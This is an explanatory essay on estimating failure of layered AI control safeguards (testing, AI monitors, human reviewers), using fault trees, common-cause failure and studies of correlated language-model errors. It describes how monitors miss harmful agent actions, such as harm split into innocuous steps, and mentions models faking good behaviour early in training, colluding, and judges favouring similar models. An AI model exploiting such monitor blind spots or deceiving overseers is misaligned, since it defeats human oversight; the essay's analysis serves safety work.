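# Why the failure modes of complex AI control strategies are hard to predict, even when the component probabilities are known

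## Layered AI safeguards and what their failure probabilities mean

An AI control strategy is a plan that combines several measures to keep an AI system from causing serious harm. These measures, called safeguards, can include a test before release or a rule that a person must approve certain actions. Analysts can try to give each safeguard a probability of failing and use those probabilities to calculate how safe the whole plan is, as engineers have done for missiles since the 1960s and for nuclear reactors since the 1970s. But even when the probabilities are right, analysts cannot tell from them how the plan will fail, and often cannot tell how likely it is to fail.

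Suppose an AI agent, a system that carries out long tasks by itself, writes and runs code on a company's servers. Three safeguards are meant to prevent it from doing serious harm. Before release, the developer tests the agent for dangerous behaviour. During use, an automatic monitor, which may itself be an AI model, checks each action and can block it. A human reviewer must also approve any action with large consequences. A dangerous case is an occasion on which the agent would do serious harm if no safeguard stopped it. In such a case, the test fails if it did not reveal the underlying behaviour, the monitor fails if it lets the action pass, and the reviewer fails by approving it. Suppose each safeguard fails in 5% of dangerous cases.

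### Why developers stack safeguards

Developers combine safeguards because they have none that they can trust alone. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, contrast this approach with what they call the unitary model, an older hope that researchers would find one technique dependable enough to use alone. They argue for dropping this hope because preventing catastrophic harm requires a very high level of safety. Existing techniques come nowhere near that level, since AI models still produce outputs that their developers worked hard to prevent. They add that every technique depends on code written by people and on machines that break, which limits how reliable any one technique can be.

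Their arithmetic shows why stacking is so attractive. A single technique that fails one time in a hundred leaves a 1% chance of disaster. Replace it with ten techniques, each ten times worse, and suppose that disaster now requires all ten to fail. If the failures are independent, the chance falls to one in ten billion. (A great deal hangs on that "if", as Dung and Mai themselves stress.)

In engineering, defence in depth means using several safeguards so that harm is prevented even if some of them fail. Nuclear plants are the standard example. Their operators aim to make normal operation highly reliable, but they also maintain surveillance systems and emergency plans in case it fails. Dung and Mai report that OpenAI lists defence in depth as a core principle of its approach to safety, and that Google DeepMind appeals to it in its plans against misuse.

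The best-known image of layered safeguards comes from *Human error* (Reason, 2000), a psychologist's paper for doctors, which compares a system's defences to slices of Swiss cheese. The slices include engineered defences such as alarms and automatic shutdowns, people such as pilots and surgeons, and procedures. Every slice has holes, but a hole in one usually does no damage because the next slice is solid at that point. An accident happens when holes in many slices line up for a moment and let a hazard through.

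For the agent, the slices are the test, the monitor and the reviewer. The 5% roughly measures how much of each slice is hole, but not where the holes are. People tend to forget that the holes in Reason's picture also move. He describes them as "continually opening, shutting, and shifting their location", so even a perfect map of them would go out of date.

In Reason's account, holes come from active failures and latent conditions. Active failures are the slips, mistakes and rule violations of people in direct contact with the system. At Chernobyl, the operators violated plant procedures and switched off one safety system after another, which set off the explosion. Latent conditions, such as understaffing or alarms that nobody trusts, come from earlier decisions by designers, managers and writers of procedures. They can lie dormant for years until they combine with an active failure and a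 local trigger. Reason thought the specific form of an active failure is often hard to foresee, but an organisation can find and repair a latent condition before anything goes wrong. A claim that failure modes are hard to predict therefore has to allow for the ones that people find in advance.

### Components, failure modes and system failure

The terms for breaking such a system into parts come from reliability engineering. Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues (1981) set them out for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission in *Fault Tree Handbook*. A component is whatever the analyst decides not to break down further. The company that runs the agent treats the monitor as a component, while the engineers who built the monitor treat it as a system with a model, an alarm threshold and a data feed, each of which could fail.

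System failure here means serious harm by the agent, which the whole set of safeguards exists to prevent. A failure mode is a specific way in which a component or a whole system fails. Vesely and colleagues distinguish it from the mechanism that produces it and from its effect on the larger system, but note that one event can be all three. "Valve unable to open" is an effect to an engineer studying the valve's actuator, a mode to the person responsible for the valve, and a mechanism to an engineer investigating why no fuel reached the engine. "The monitor raised no alarm" can likewise be an effect, a mode or a mechanism. Dung and Mai use "failure mode" slightly differently, for a condition under which a technique has a non-negligible chance of failing. It makes sense to combine the two senses, because knowing how a safeguard will fail means knowing both what will go wrong and under which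 conditions.

An example in the handbook shows how much the failure mode can matter even when the component's failure probability stays fixed. Two amplifiers run in parallel, either of which can do the job alone, and each fails with probability 1 in 1,000. If the system goes down only when both fail, and the failures are independent, its failure probability is one in a million. But only 90% of the failures are open circuits, which are harmless as long as the other amplifier works. Another 5% are short circuits, and a short in either amplifier takes down the whole system. The last 5% are a mixture of 28 other modes, which Vesely and colleagues cautiously treat as equally dangerous. Counting the dangerous modes of both amplifiers, the probability that a single fault takes down the system is 2 in 10,000, which is 200 times the first estimate.

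### A fault tree for the agent

A fault tree is a diagram that starts from the system failure and works backwards to the combinations of smaller failures that could produce it. It mainly uses two kinds of junctions, called gates. The event above an AND gate happens only if all the events below it happen, while the event above an OR gate happens if at least one of them does.

For the agent, the event at the top is "a harmful action takes effect". Directly below it sits an AND gate with four inputs. A dangerous case arises (call this D), the test misses the behaviour, the monitor lets the action pass, and the reviewer approves it. Each of the last three can come about in more than one way, so each gets an OR gate of its own:

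- The test misses the behaviour because no test task calls it forth (T1), or because it appears and the people grading the test take it for an ordinary bug (T2).
- The monitor lets the action pass because the action never reaches it (M1), or because it rates the action as harmless (M2).
- The reviewer approves the action without reading it (R1), or reads it and misunderstands it (R2).

With a dot for AND and a plus sign for OR, the tree becomes a line of algebra:

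Harm = D · (T1 + T2) · (M1 + M2) · (R1 + R2)

Multiplying out the brackets gives eight products, such as D · T1 · M2 · R1. Each is a minimal cut set, a combination of failures that is enough to cause system failure but would not be if any one of them were removed. In D · T1 · M2 · R1, the test tasks never elicited the behaviour, the monitor rated the action as harmless, and the reviewer approved it without reading it. In D · T2 · M1 · R2, the graders saw the behaviour but took it for a bug, the action bypassed the monitor, and the reviewer read it carefully but misjudged it. Both combinations may lead to the same harm, but they need almost entirely different repairs.

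The three 5% figures do not distinguish between these eight stories. A reviewer who fails in 5% of cases may fail only by not reading, only by misunderstanding, or by any mixture of the two.

Minimal cut sets can differ in size, and the smaller ones deserve attention first. In one of the handbook's examples, two pumps side by side send water through a single valve to a reactor. The minimal cut sets for "no water reaches the reactor" are the valve alone and the two pumps together. The second pump backs up the first, but neither helps if the valve is closed. The agent's tree, as drawn, has no part like this valve, but any part that several safeguards all depend on would act as one.

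An analyst who wants a number for the top event attaches probabilities to the events at the bottom and carries them upwards. For an OR gate with two inputs the rule is

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B)

and when the probabilities are small, analysts often drop the last term and simply add. Vesely and colleagues put the resulting error at no more than about ten per cent for events with probabilities below 0.1, and it errs on the side of caution. For an AND gate the rule is

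P(A and B) = P(A) · P(B given A)

where the second factor is the probability of B once A has happened. Only if A makes no difference to B can the analyst put plain P(B) in its place.

Vesely and colleagues stress that OR gates do not represent causation, because the events below an OR gate are the same event as the one above, described more specifically. For example, "the reviewer approves the action without reading it" is one version of "the reviewer approves the action", not a cause of it. AND gates show how much backup the design has, while OR gates list the ways each thing can go wrong, which somebody has to think of.

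### The same example as an event tree

An event tree starts from an initiating event and traces what happens next, with a fork wherever a safeguard either works or fails. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the forward-looking counterpart of the fault tree, which traces a failure back to its causes.

The agent's event tree begins when the developer finishes an agent that has a harmful tendency. At the first fork, the test either reveals the tendency, in which case the developer holds the agent back, or misses it, and the agent goes into service. When the agent later starts a harmful action, the monitor either blocks it or lets it pass. If it passes, the reviewer either rejects it or approves it. The tree has four endings, and only the last, in which the reviewer approves the action, is a system failure.

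Every fork after the first requires a conditional probability. At the monitor's fork, this is the chance that the monitor misses a case the test has already missed, and at the reviewer's fork, it is the chance that the reviewer approves an action that got past both the test and the monitor. The cases that reach these later safeguards may be harder than average, easier, or no different, and we can't tell which from a 5% failure rate over all dangerous cases.

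Both kinds of tree come from industries where failures can do great harm. According to Boeing, Bell Telephone Laboratories conceived the fault tree in 1962, and Boeing then applied it to the Minuteman intercontinental missile. Vesely and colleagues mention that analysts covered the entire missile with three trees, one each for an inadvertent programmed launch, an accidental motor ignition and a launch caused by a fault.

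Nuclear engineers took the method much further. Wellock recounts in *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* that by March 1972 the US Atomic Energy Commission had recruited Norman Rasmussen, a professor of nuclear engineering at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to estimate the probability and consequences of a major reactor accident. A modern reactor had thousands of safety components. Rasmussen proposed to calculate probabilities for innumerable chains of component failures and add them up, using more powerful computers and a growing body of operating data. The *Reactor Safety Study* took three years and $3 million, and appeared in 1975. Jackson and colleagues call it the first large-scale use of fault trees and event trees to estimate the probability of a catastrophic failure in a complex engineered system. Engineers now call the general practice probabilistic risk assessment.

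According to a Nuclear Regulatory Commission history of the study, Rasmussen's team had to identify the important routes to a meltdown when no such accident had ever happened, and limited data left their calculations uncertain. AI developers will recognise this difficulty. The team built the total probability up from parts because they had no count of past meltdowns to check against.

### What a figure of 5% means

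A component probability is the probability that one safeguard or part, considered on its own, fails under stated conditions. People tend to leave out the conditions when they discuss these probabilities.

Vesely and colleagues define probability as a frequency. If an experiment is repeated N times and an outcome occurs N₁ times, the probability of that outcome is the limit that N₁/N approaches as N grows, provided there is one. For example, if the monitor's makers run it on 1,000 recorded dangerous cases and it misses 50, they would estimate a miss rate of 5%. Because the sample is finite, the long-run rate could differ from this estimate, and the usual margin of error puts it between about 3.6% and 6.4%.

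For other safeguards, there may be no record of failures to count. The developer tests each new agent once or a few times before release, and nobody has a record of a thousand similar agents whose dangerous tendencies later came to light. A 5% failure probability for the test is therefore a degree of belief, an expert's judgement of how likely the test is to miss something. A careful expert can judge this well, but the figure still depends on the expert's assumptions about what the agent is like and how people will use it, just as a frequency depends on the circumstances of the trials.

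The handbook makes this precise for hardware by distinguishing primary from secondary faults. Suppose a pressure tank is designed to hold pressures up to some limit. If a bad weld makes it burst below the limit, that is a primary fault, because the tank failed in conditions for which it was qualified. If it bursts above the limit, that is a secondary fault. A fault tree shows the two as separate events under an OR gate, because the probability of the first is no guide to the probability of the second. A workshop can pressurise a thousand tanks to just below the limit and learn almost nothing about what they will do at twice the pressure. One of the standard worksheets that Vesely and colleagues describe has a column for the operational and environmental variables to which a component is sensitive.

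A monitor for AI agents has no rated pressure stamped on its side, so it is much harder to tell when it has left the conditions for which its makers checked it. The effect on its error rate can be large all the same. Suppose that in service nine dangerous cases out of ten resemble those in the test set, and the monitor misses 5% of them as before. The tenth is of a kind that the test set lacked, and the monitor misses half of these. Its overall miss rate is now

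0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 50% = 9.5%

which is nearly double, and nothing about the monitor has changed. Nor would a larger test set of the old kind have helped. With 100,000 cases in place of 1,000, the makers would have known the 5% very exactly, and it would have been the wrong number for the job.

Human reviewers' error rates also depend on their working conditions. Reason lists time pressure, understaffing, fatigue and inexperience among the workplace conditions that provoke errors. A reviewer who misses 5% of dangerous actions in a trial with twenty decisions a day could miss a much larger share with four hundred.

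### Four things one might know

Someone who asks how far the company can rely on its three safeguards might want to know any of four things, which are easy to confuse.

The component probabilities are the most modest of them: 5% for the test, 5% for the monitor, 5% for the reviewer.

Then there are the joint probabilities, which concern several failures in the same case. How often do the test and the monitor both miss? How often do all three safeguards? Written out in full, the last of these is

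P(test, monitor and reviewer all fail) = P(test fails) · P(monitor fails given that the test failed) · P(reviewer fails given that both failed)

and the component probabilities supply only the first factor directly.

The system's failure rate is how often serious harm occurs, per year or per thousand tasks. To calculate this rate from the joint probabilities, the company also has to know how often dangerous cases arise and be sure that every path to serious harm goes through all three safeguards.

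The last unknown is which mechanism will cause the harm. It could be one of the eight cut sets or something that is not on the tree.

The gap that people most often overlook is the one between a failure rate and a mechanism. Life insurance is an example. Suppose an insurer has 10,000 clients of about the same age and health, each with a 1% chance of dying within the year, based on past records. The insurer can expect about 100 deaths and, if the deaths are independent, would be surprised by fewer than 80 or more than 120. Knowing this rate is enough to set premiums and decide how much money to keep in reserve. But the insurer does not know which clients will die, or whether a given client would die from a stroke, a fall or an infection caught too late.

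Insurers have tables of deaths by cause, and can use them to work out that heart disease is the most likely cause of death for a certain kind of client. They made those tables by separately counting a very large number of deaths by cause, not by deriving them from the death rate. Even then, the tables only divide a client's risk among broad categories, and don't identify the particular chain of events that will kill him.

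The insurer has little need to know the mechanism, because its business depends on totals. A doctor trying to keep one client alive needs to know what is going wrong in that client's body, and the company with the AI agent is closer to the doctor's position. The company can add test tasks that draw out a behaviour, close a gap in what reaches the monitor, or give the reviewer fewer decisions a day. Each remedy helps with some mechanisms and is useless against others, so the company can't choose between them from the failure rate alone. It also lacks the insurer's records. If the harm is a catastrophe, there aren't thousands of past cases from which to estimate even the rate.

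People can also know how a safeguard fails without knowing how likely the failure is. For example, a manager who notices that reviewers approve whatever arrives in the last half hour of a shift can fix the problem without estimating its probability. This is the kind of latent condition that Reason thought organisations could find in advance.

To forecast how the agent's safeguards will fail, an analyst who starts with three 5% failure probabilities from tests must estimate what each would be in deployment, combine them into joint probabilities, list the minimal cut sets, and identify which cut set will actually occur. Which of these steps fails for AI control strategies, and why?

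## Safeguards that fail together

Even if all three 5% figures are correct for the conditions in which the agent will work, the company can't calculate from them alone how often the test, the monitor and the reviewer will all fail in the same case.

### How much three numbers leave open

In a dangerous case, each safeguard either works or fails, so three safeguards have eight possible patterns of success and failure. The probabilities of these patterns must add up to one, so seven numbers are enough to specify them all. The component probabilities provide three of those numbers. The other four are how often each of the three pairs fails together and how often all three safeguards do. In general, n safeguards have n component probabilities, but specifying their joint distribution takes 2ⁿ − 1 numbers. For ten safeguards, the component probabilities provide only 10 of the 1,023 numbers needed.

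Suppose three safeguards each miss 500 of the same 10,000 dangerous cases. If all three miss the same 500, harm gets through in 5% of cases. If no two safeguards miss the same case, harm never gets through. If their misses are independent, harm should get through in about 0.0125% of cases, or one or two of the 10,000. All three situations are consistent with each safeguard's 5% miss rate.

The limits on what can happen are known as the Fréchet bounds, after the French mathematician Maurice Fréchet. For safeguards with failure probabilities p₁ to pₙ,

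max(0, p₁ + … + pₙ − (n − 1)) ≤ P(all fail) ≤ the smallest p

The upper bound holds because the safeguards can't all fail more often than the best of them fails. The lower bound rises above zero only when the safeguards fail so often that they must sometimes all fail together. For example, three safeguards that each fail in 80% of cases must all fail together in at least 40%. For three safeguards that each fail in 5% of cases, the bounds are 0 and 5%, and assuming independence gives 0.0125%, near the bottom of that range. An analyst who wrongly assumes independence here can overestimate the risk by at most 0.0125 percentage points, but can underestimate it by up to a factor of 400.

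Checking the safeguards in pairs doesn't determine how often all three fail together. Say the company finds that each pair fails together in 0.25% of cases, as independence predicts. The probability that all three fail could still be anything from 0 to 0.25%, and the top of that range is twenty times the figure independence predicts.

The company could instead count triple failures directly, but to be 95% confident that the true rate is no higher than 0.0125% (one in 8,000), it would need about 24,000 dangerous cases without a triple failure. The ten techniques in Dung and Mai's example would all fail together once in ten billion cases if they failed independently, so testing that rate the same way would take 30 billion cases. Two NASA researchers, Butler and Finelli, concluded in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that when the required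 reliability is that high, no experiment can justify assuming that separately written programs fail independently. They also thought the informal arguments for independence were too weak to justify treating it as an axiom.

### One case in a hundred

A large gap between the independent figure and the true one can arise without anybody measuring anything wrongly. Suppose that 1% of dangerous cases are of an awkward kind, perhaps because the agent does the damage through a long series of steps that each look harmless. In these cases, every safeguard fails with probability 0.9. In the other 99%, every safeguard fails with probability 0.0414. Within each kind of case, the safeguards fail independently. The average failure probability of each safeguard is then

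0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.0414 = 0.05

which is the same 5% as before. But the probability that all three fail is

0.01 × 0.9³ + 0.99 × 0.0414³ ≈ 0.0074

or about 0.74%, some 59 times the independent figure. About 99% of the triple failures come from the awkward 1% of cases.

The event tree would show the effect at its later forks. The test misses 5% of cases, as expected. The monitor misses nearly 20% of the cases that got past the test, because those are more likely to be hard to catch. The reviewer, the last safeguard, works 95% of the time overall but approves about 75% of the cases that both the test and the monitor have missed.

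Suppose the company halves all three safeguards' failure rates in ordinary cases. Each component probability falls from 5% to just under 3%. If the failures were independent, the chance of a triple failure would fall by almost four fifths. The real chance falls only from 0.74% to 0.73%, because almost all triple failures happen in the awkward cases. To do better, the company has to find out what makes those cases awkward. It couldn't learn this even from an exact joint probability, because the same 0.74% could come from harm spread over many small steps, from a programming language that none of the safeguards handles well, or from something nobody has thought of.

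### One cause, several failures

A common-cause failure happens when one shared cause makes several parts fail. One occurred at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama in March 1975, a few months before the final *Reactor Safety Study* appeared. Workers were using a lit candle to look for air leaks where electrical cables passed through a wall. The flame set fire to the foam that sealed the opening, and the fire spread along the cables, burning for about seven hours and damaging more than 1,600 of them. Some of the cables served emergency cooling systems that were supposed to back each other up, and the operators of one reactor lost those systems. They kept the fuel under water with other pumps that the designers had not intended for emergency cooling, and no significant radiation escaped.

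The cooling systems had separate pumps and valves, and an analyst could have estimated a sound failure probability for each from its record of breakdowns. But the systems' cables ran close together. An analyst can include a shared cause like this in a fault tree, as one event that feeds several branches, but only after thinking of it.

In the mid-1970s, Karl Fleming, an engineer at the company General Atomic, proposed a simple way to allow for common causes without listing them all. His beta-factor model splits each part's failure probability p in two. A fraction β of the failures come from causes that take out all the similar parts at once, and the rest are independent. For three parts, the probability that all fail is roughly

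βp + ((1 − β)p)³

With p at 5% and β at 10%, the common cause contributes 0.5% and independent failures contribute 0.009%. The total, about 0.51%, is about 40 times what it would be under full independence. With β at only 1%, the total is about 0.06%, still five times the figure for full independence.

The first term doesn't shrink as parts are added, so the risk can't fall below βp, however many backups there are. If β is 10%, the probability that Dung and Mai's ten techniques all fail is 1%, the same as for the single, better technique they replaced. If β is only 1%, the probability is 0.1%, which is ten million times what it would be if the failures were independent.

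Engineers usually estimate β from records of past breakdowns in similar equipment, by counting how often several parts failed together. AI safeguards have no comparable record. The model is also crude, since in its basic form a common cause disables either every part or none. Later versions add separate numbers for causes that disable only some of the parts, such as two of three, but for AI safeguards those numbers would also have to be estimated without such records. An analyst can use β to see how much a common cause could matter, but not to identify the cause, which could be a fire, a flood or a badly trained maintenance crew.

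Engineers can move cables apart after a fire like the one at Browns Ferry, but distance doesn't help when two units share a design fault. Europe's Ariane 5 rocket made its first flight on 4 June 1996. It carried two inertial reference units, which work out a rocket's position and motion. One was active and the other was a backup running alongside it. Both ran the same software, reused from Ariane 4. Part of it converted a number related to the rocket's horizontal velocity into a format that could hold values only up to 32,767. On Ariane 4 the number always fitted, but Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity much faster, and about 37 seconds into the flight sequence the number became too large. The backup unit shut down, and the active unit shut down for the same reason about a twentieth of a second later. The main computer then read an error message from the active unit as flight data and swung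 the engine nozzles to one side, and the rocket broke up.

The backup would have helped against a random hardware fault, because if a circuit in one unit burns out, the circuit in the other is probably fine. With the software fault, the probability that the second unit would fail, given that the first had, was practically one. The inquiry board found that the designers had thought mainly of random hardware faults, for which it makes sense to shut down the faulty unit and switch to the backup.

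### Programs written independently

N-version programming tries to avoid the shared faults of identical software by having separate teams write N programs from the same specification, in the hope that they will make different mistakes. The programs run side by side, and the system uses the majority answer.

John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this in 1984 and published their full account in 1986 as *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They had 27 students at two universities, nine in Virginia and eighteen in California, each write a program for the same simplified missile-defence problem. The program had to read radar data, check a list of geometrical conditions and decide whether to launch an interceptor. They told the students not to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass 200 randomly generated test cases, a different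 set for each program so that the tests would not filter out the same faults everywhere. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on one million further cases and compared every output with that of a reference program, which had itself been through several million tests.

Six of the 27 programs never failed, and the worst got more than 99% of the cases right. If failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed on the same case about 127 times, based on their individual failure rates. It happened 1,255 times. On two cases, eight programs failed together. Knight and Leveson's test statistic for independence was about 100, and anything above 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence at the 99% level.

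About half of the faults involved more than one program. For example, students had to decide whether three points lay on a straight line, and did so by looking at the angle between them. The points are in line if the angle is 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one student forgot the 180-degree case. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is harmless in pure mathematics but can go wrong when a computer rounds its numbers. Programs from one university shared failures with programs from the other, and the student with the most experience of this kind of programming had several faults in common with others.

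Knight and Leveson offer a possible explanation for why shared faults were so prominent. Compilers and tests often catch the slips that only one person would make. The faults that remain may come mostly from misunderstandings that many people share, including the people who write the tests. If so, testing can improve each program while increasing the share of its remaining faults that the other programs also have.

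Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles, a leading advocate of N-version programming, rejected the result, as did his former students John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph. They argued that Knight and Leveson had studied a casual classroom exercise, and that strict development rules would have eliminated most of the faults before the programs went into use. They also pointed to their own experiment with six versions in six programming languages, in which identical faults were rare.

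Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, answered that their critics had counted identical faults but had never tested whether the programs failed independently. In their own experiment, many coincident failures came from faults that looked unrelated and were in different parts of the code, so comparing the programs line by line would not have shown that they would fail on the same inputs. They also cited a NASA-led study, with Kelly himself among the researchers, that rejected independence among 20 programs from four universities.

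This is one side's account of a bitter argument, but the NASA result makes it hard to blame everything on sloppy students. The critics had a stronger argument about scale, since the programs were only a few hundred lines long. Knight and Leveson had said from the start that their conclusion applied to the one problem they had studied.

The extra versions did improve reliability, and the experimenters had never claimed otherwise. A single program failed on average about 700 times in a million cases, while groups of three, deciding by vote, failed about 40 times, a roughly seventeenfold improvement. A calculation from the component probabilities, assuming independent failures, would have predicted about one failure, an improvement of several hundredfold. *Modelling software design diversity*, a review by Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), reported much the same fifteen years later. Diverse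 programs can be expected to be more reliable than one alone, but specialists don't agree on how much more, and it is hard to measure how strongly the failures in a particular system depend on each other.

### Why the hard cases are hard for everyone

The failures in the experiment were linked even though nobody copied from anybody else. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, explained why this should happen before the results appeared. They imagine a large population of programmers who might have written the program. For each possible input x, θ(x) is the proportion of them whose program would fail on x. An easy input has a θ near zero, and an input on which almost everyone's program would fail has a θ near one.

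Now choose two programmers at random and run their programs on the same randomly chosen input. For any fixed x, the two fail independently, so both fail with probability θ(x)². To get the overall probability, average over all the inputs that the system will meet:

P(both fail) = average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

The first term on the right is the probability of joint failure if failures were independent. The second measures how much difficulty varies between inputs, and it is zero only if practically every input is equally hard. Programmers who work in complete isolation will therefore still produce programs with correlated failures if some inputs are harder than others. Knight and Leveson had some direct evidence of such differences, because their students gave surprisingly similar answers when asked which parts of the problem had been the most difficult.

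The agent example fits this model exactly, with a θ of 0.9 for the awkward 1% of cases and 0.0414 for the rest. The average θ is 5% and its variance is about 0.0073. Two safeguards therefore both fail in about 0.98% of cases, compared with 0.25% if they failed independently.

Eckhardt and Lee also found that adding versions doesn't always help when the result is decided by majority vote. On an input where θ is 0.9, a single program fails 90% of the time, but a majority of three fails 97% of the time, because the wrong programs outvote the right one. The agent's safeguards don't vote. Any one of them can stop the harm alone, so adding another can't increase the chance that they all miss a case, but it may reduce that chance only slightly. Going from three safeguards of the same kind to ten lowers the chance that all fail from 0.74% to 0.35%. If the safeguards failed independently, the chance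 with ten would be about one in ten trillion.

Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller later extended the model to versions that come from different processes. One team might work in a different language, say, or use a different algorithm, so the inputs that are hard for team A need not be hard for team B. Each process has its own difficulty function, and

P(both fail) = (average of θ_A) × (average of θ_B) + covariance of θ_A and θ_B

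The covariance is positive if the same inputs tend to be hard for both. Unlike a variance, it can also be negative, in which case they miss fewer cases together than they would if their misses were independent. Suppose half of all dangerous cases involve code and half involve persuasion, and a monitor misses 9% of the code cases and 1% of the persuasion cases, or 5% on average. If a second monitor has the same miss rates, 0.41% of cases will get past both. If its rates are reversed, it will still miss 5% on average, but only 0.09% of cases will get past both. With independent misses, the figure would be 0.25%.

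So diversity is most valuable when it is aimed at a known weakness. Choosing different teams or methods in the hope that their weaknesses will differ may achieve little. A safeguard that is worse on average can even be the better choice. Suppose the reviewer in the earlier example, who fails in 5% of cases overall, is replaced by one who fails in 20% of all cases, whether or not they belong to the awkward 1%. A comparison of component probabilities alone would favor the old reviewer, because the new one fails four times as often, but the replacement cuts the chance that all three safeguards fail from 0.74% to about 0.2%.

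To make such a choice, the manager has to know roughly where each safeguard fails. The manager also needs some of this knowledge to get the joint probability right, so they can't leave the details of the failures until after estimating the probabilities, although people often imagine the work in that order.

### Alignment techniques with the same weaknesses

For AI, Dung and Mai made a first attempt to find out which techniques share weaknesses. They chose seven techniques for making an AI system behave as intended:

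- Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model towards answers that human raters prefer.
- Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) replaces or supplements the raters with an AI evaluator that follows written principles.
- Weak-to-strong generalisation trains a capable model on the judgements of a less capable supervisor.
- Debate trains AI systems to argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge.
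- Representation engineering finds patterns of activity inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty, and changes them.
- Scientist AI is a proposal for a system that explains and predicts but has no goals of its own.
- Iterated amplification has a person split a hard task into easier ones for weaker AI systems, and trains a stronger system on the combined result.

They then asked how each technique would fare under seven conditions. Developers may be unwilling to accept its financial cost or the loss in performance. AI capabilities may become extreme or advance in sudden jumps. A model may learn early in training to fake good behaviour. Several AI systems may collude. Training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, may make a model misbehave much more widely, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Checking an answer may be hardly easier than producing it. A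 model may apply what it learned in safety training to new situations in dangerous ways.

The table gives their verdicts. "Weak" means the condition is a failure mode of the technique, a dash means it isn't, and a question mark means they could not decide.

| Technique | Cost | Capability jumps | Early deception | Collusion | Emergent misalignment | Hard checking | Bad generalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
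| RLHF | – | weak | weak | – | weak | weak | weak |
| RLAIF | – | weak | weak | weak | weak | weak | weak |
| Weak-to-strong | – | weak | weak | weak | weak | weak | weak |
| Debate | ? | weak | – | weak | weak | weak | weak |
| Representation engineering | – | – | weak | – | – | – | weak |
| Scientist AI | weak | ? | – | ? | – | – | – |
| Iterated amplification | weak | – | – | – | – | – | weak |

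RLAIF and weak-to-strong generalisation have identical rows, and RLHF differs only in giving AI systems no opportunity to collude. These three techniques are also the easiest to fit into the way companies train models today. If a developer stacks all three, five of the seven conditions weaken every layer. Dung and Mai attribute this to the techniques' common training process and their shared reliance on the assumption that judging an answer is easier than producing it.

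Debate and representation engineering complement each other much better, because only bad generalisation weakens both. Dung and Mai therefore want more research on combining them, though they note that nobody has yet shown debate working in the training of a leading general-purpose model. Scientist AI and iterated amplification also have few weaknesses in the table, but both are expensive, and they offer no protection if companies are unwilling to pay for them. It is also unclear whether techniques can be stacked at all. Debate and iterated amplification assume that a model acquires its abilities and its good behaviour in the same process, whereas today's models acquire most of their abilities before safety training starts.

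Some verdicts in Dung and Mai's table are less certain than they look, because their discussion contradicts the table in three places. They write that iterated amplification may be open to both deception and collusion, but the table marks it as open to neither. They also call capability jumps a failure mode of Scientist AI, but the table marks this as unclear. If the discussion is right, iterated amplification has four weaknesses instead of two and looks much less promising.

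They describe the whole analysis as exploratory and highly uncertain, and say that their lists of techniques and failure modes are incomplete. They deliberately left out monitoring, safety tests and legal controls, so two of the agent's three safeguards are of kinds the table doesn't cover. They also judged only whether the chance of failure was "non-negligible", and gave no probabilities. Two techniques that are both weak under some condition might fail together in 1% of the cases where it holds, or in 90%. The table therefore doesn't give the joint probability of failure, though it can help a developer spot a stack that is less diverse than it looks.

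### Language models that make the same mistakes

Researchers have measured how much the errors of different language models overlap. This matters to a company that wants to use AI models to check an AI agent. The company could use one model to grade the agent's test results and another to monitor the agent, and choose models from different developers in the hope that they will have different blind spots.

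*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compares the answers of several hundred models to multiple-choice questions. One collection had 71 models and about 14,000 questions, each with three wrong answers. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the third of the time expected if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. In a second collection, with 349 models and mostly ten choices per question, the agreement was 42%, compared with about 13% for random picks.

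Models from the same company or with the same basic architecture tended to agree more, as one would expect. But more accurate models also agreed more in their errors, even after Kim and colleagues controlled for company and architecture. One model from Google and one from a company called Writer had no publicly stated connection, yet they gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong.

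These percentages measure how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. They aren't joint failure probabilities, because they don't show how often both are wrong. Matching errors are still dangerous when one model checks another's work, because the checker will accept a wrong answer if it would have given the same one. When Kim and colleagues used models as judges, each judge overrated the models that were less accurate than itself, and some overrated models from their own company by a wide margin.

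Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, started from the problem that good models agree a lot simply because they are usually right. Two independent models with 90% accuracy will both be right on 81% of questions. Their measure of similarity takes out the agreement that one would expect by chance from models of that accuracy:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

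A value of zero means that two models agree no more than independent ones would, and a positive value means that they make some of the same mistakes. (The full version also uses the probabilities that each model assigns to the possible answers.)

Goel and colleagues then had nine models judge other models' written answers without an answer key. Judges gave higher scores to models similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84 between score and similarity. Part of this correlation arose because models similar to a good judge tend to be good themselves. After the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. Using a judge from another developer therefore doesn't remove the bias if the two models are similar.

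In a separate comparison of 130 models, similarity rose with capability, even between models from different developers. Models were only slightly more similar on harder questions than on easier ones, so difficulty alone doesn't seem to explain the trend. If the trend continues, a company that replaces both its monitor and its test grader with better models could make each less likely to fail, but a larger share of the remaining failures could coincide. The probability that both fail together might go down or up, depending on which effect is larger.

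Both studies used models that are now well behind the best ones, and neither tested monitors watching for harmful actions. Answering multiple-choice questions is very different from checking an agent's code. Goel and colleagues also stress that they found a correlation between similarity and biased judging, but did not show that one causes the other. Showing causation would require making a model less similar without making it less capable, which nobody knows how to do reliably. The results are good evidence against assuming that models from different companies fail independently, but they don't establish how correlated the failures of monitors would be.

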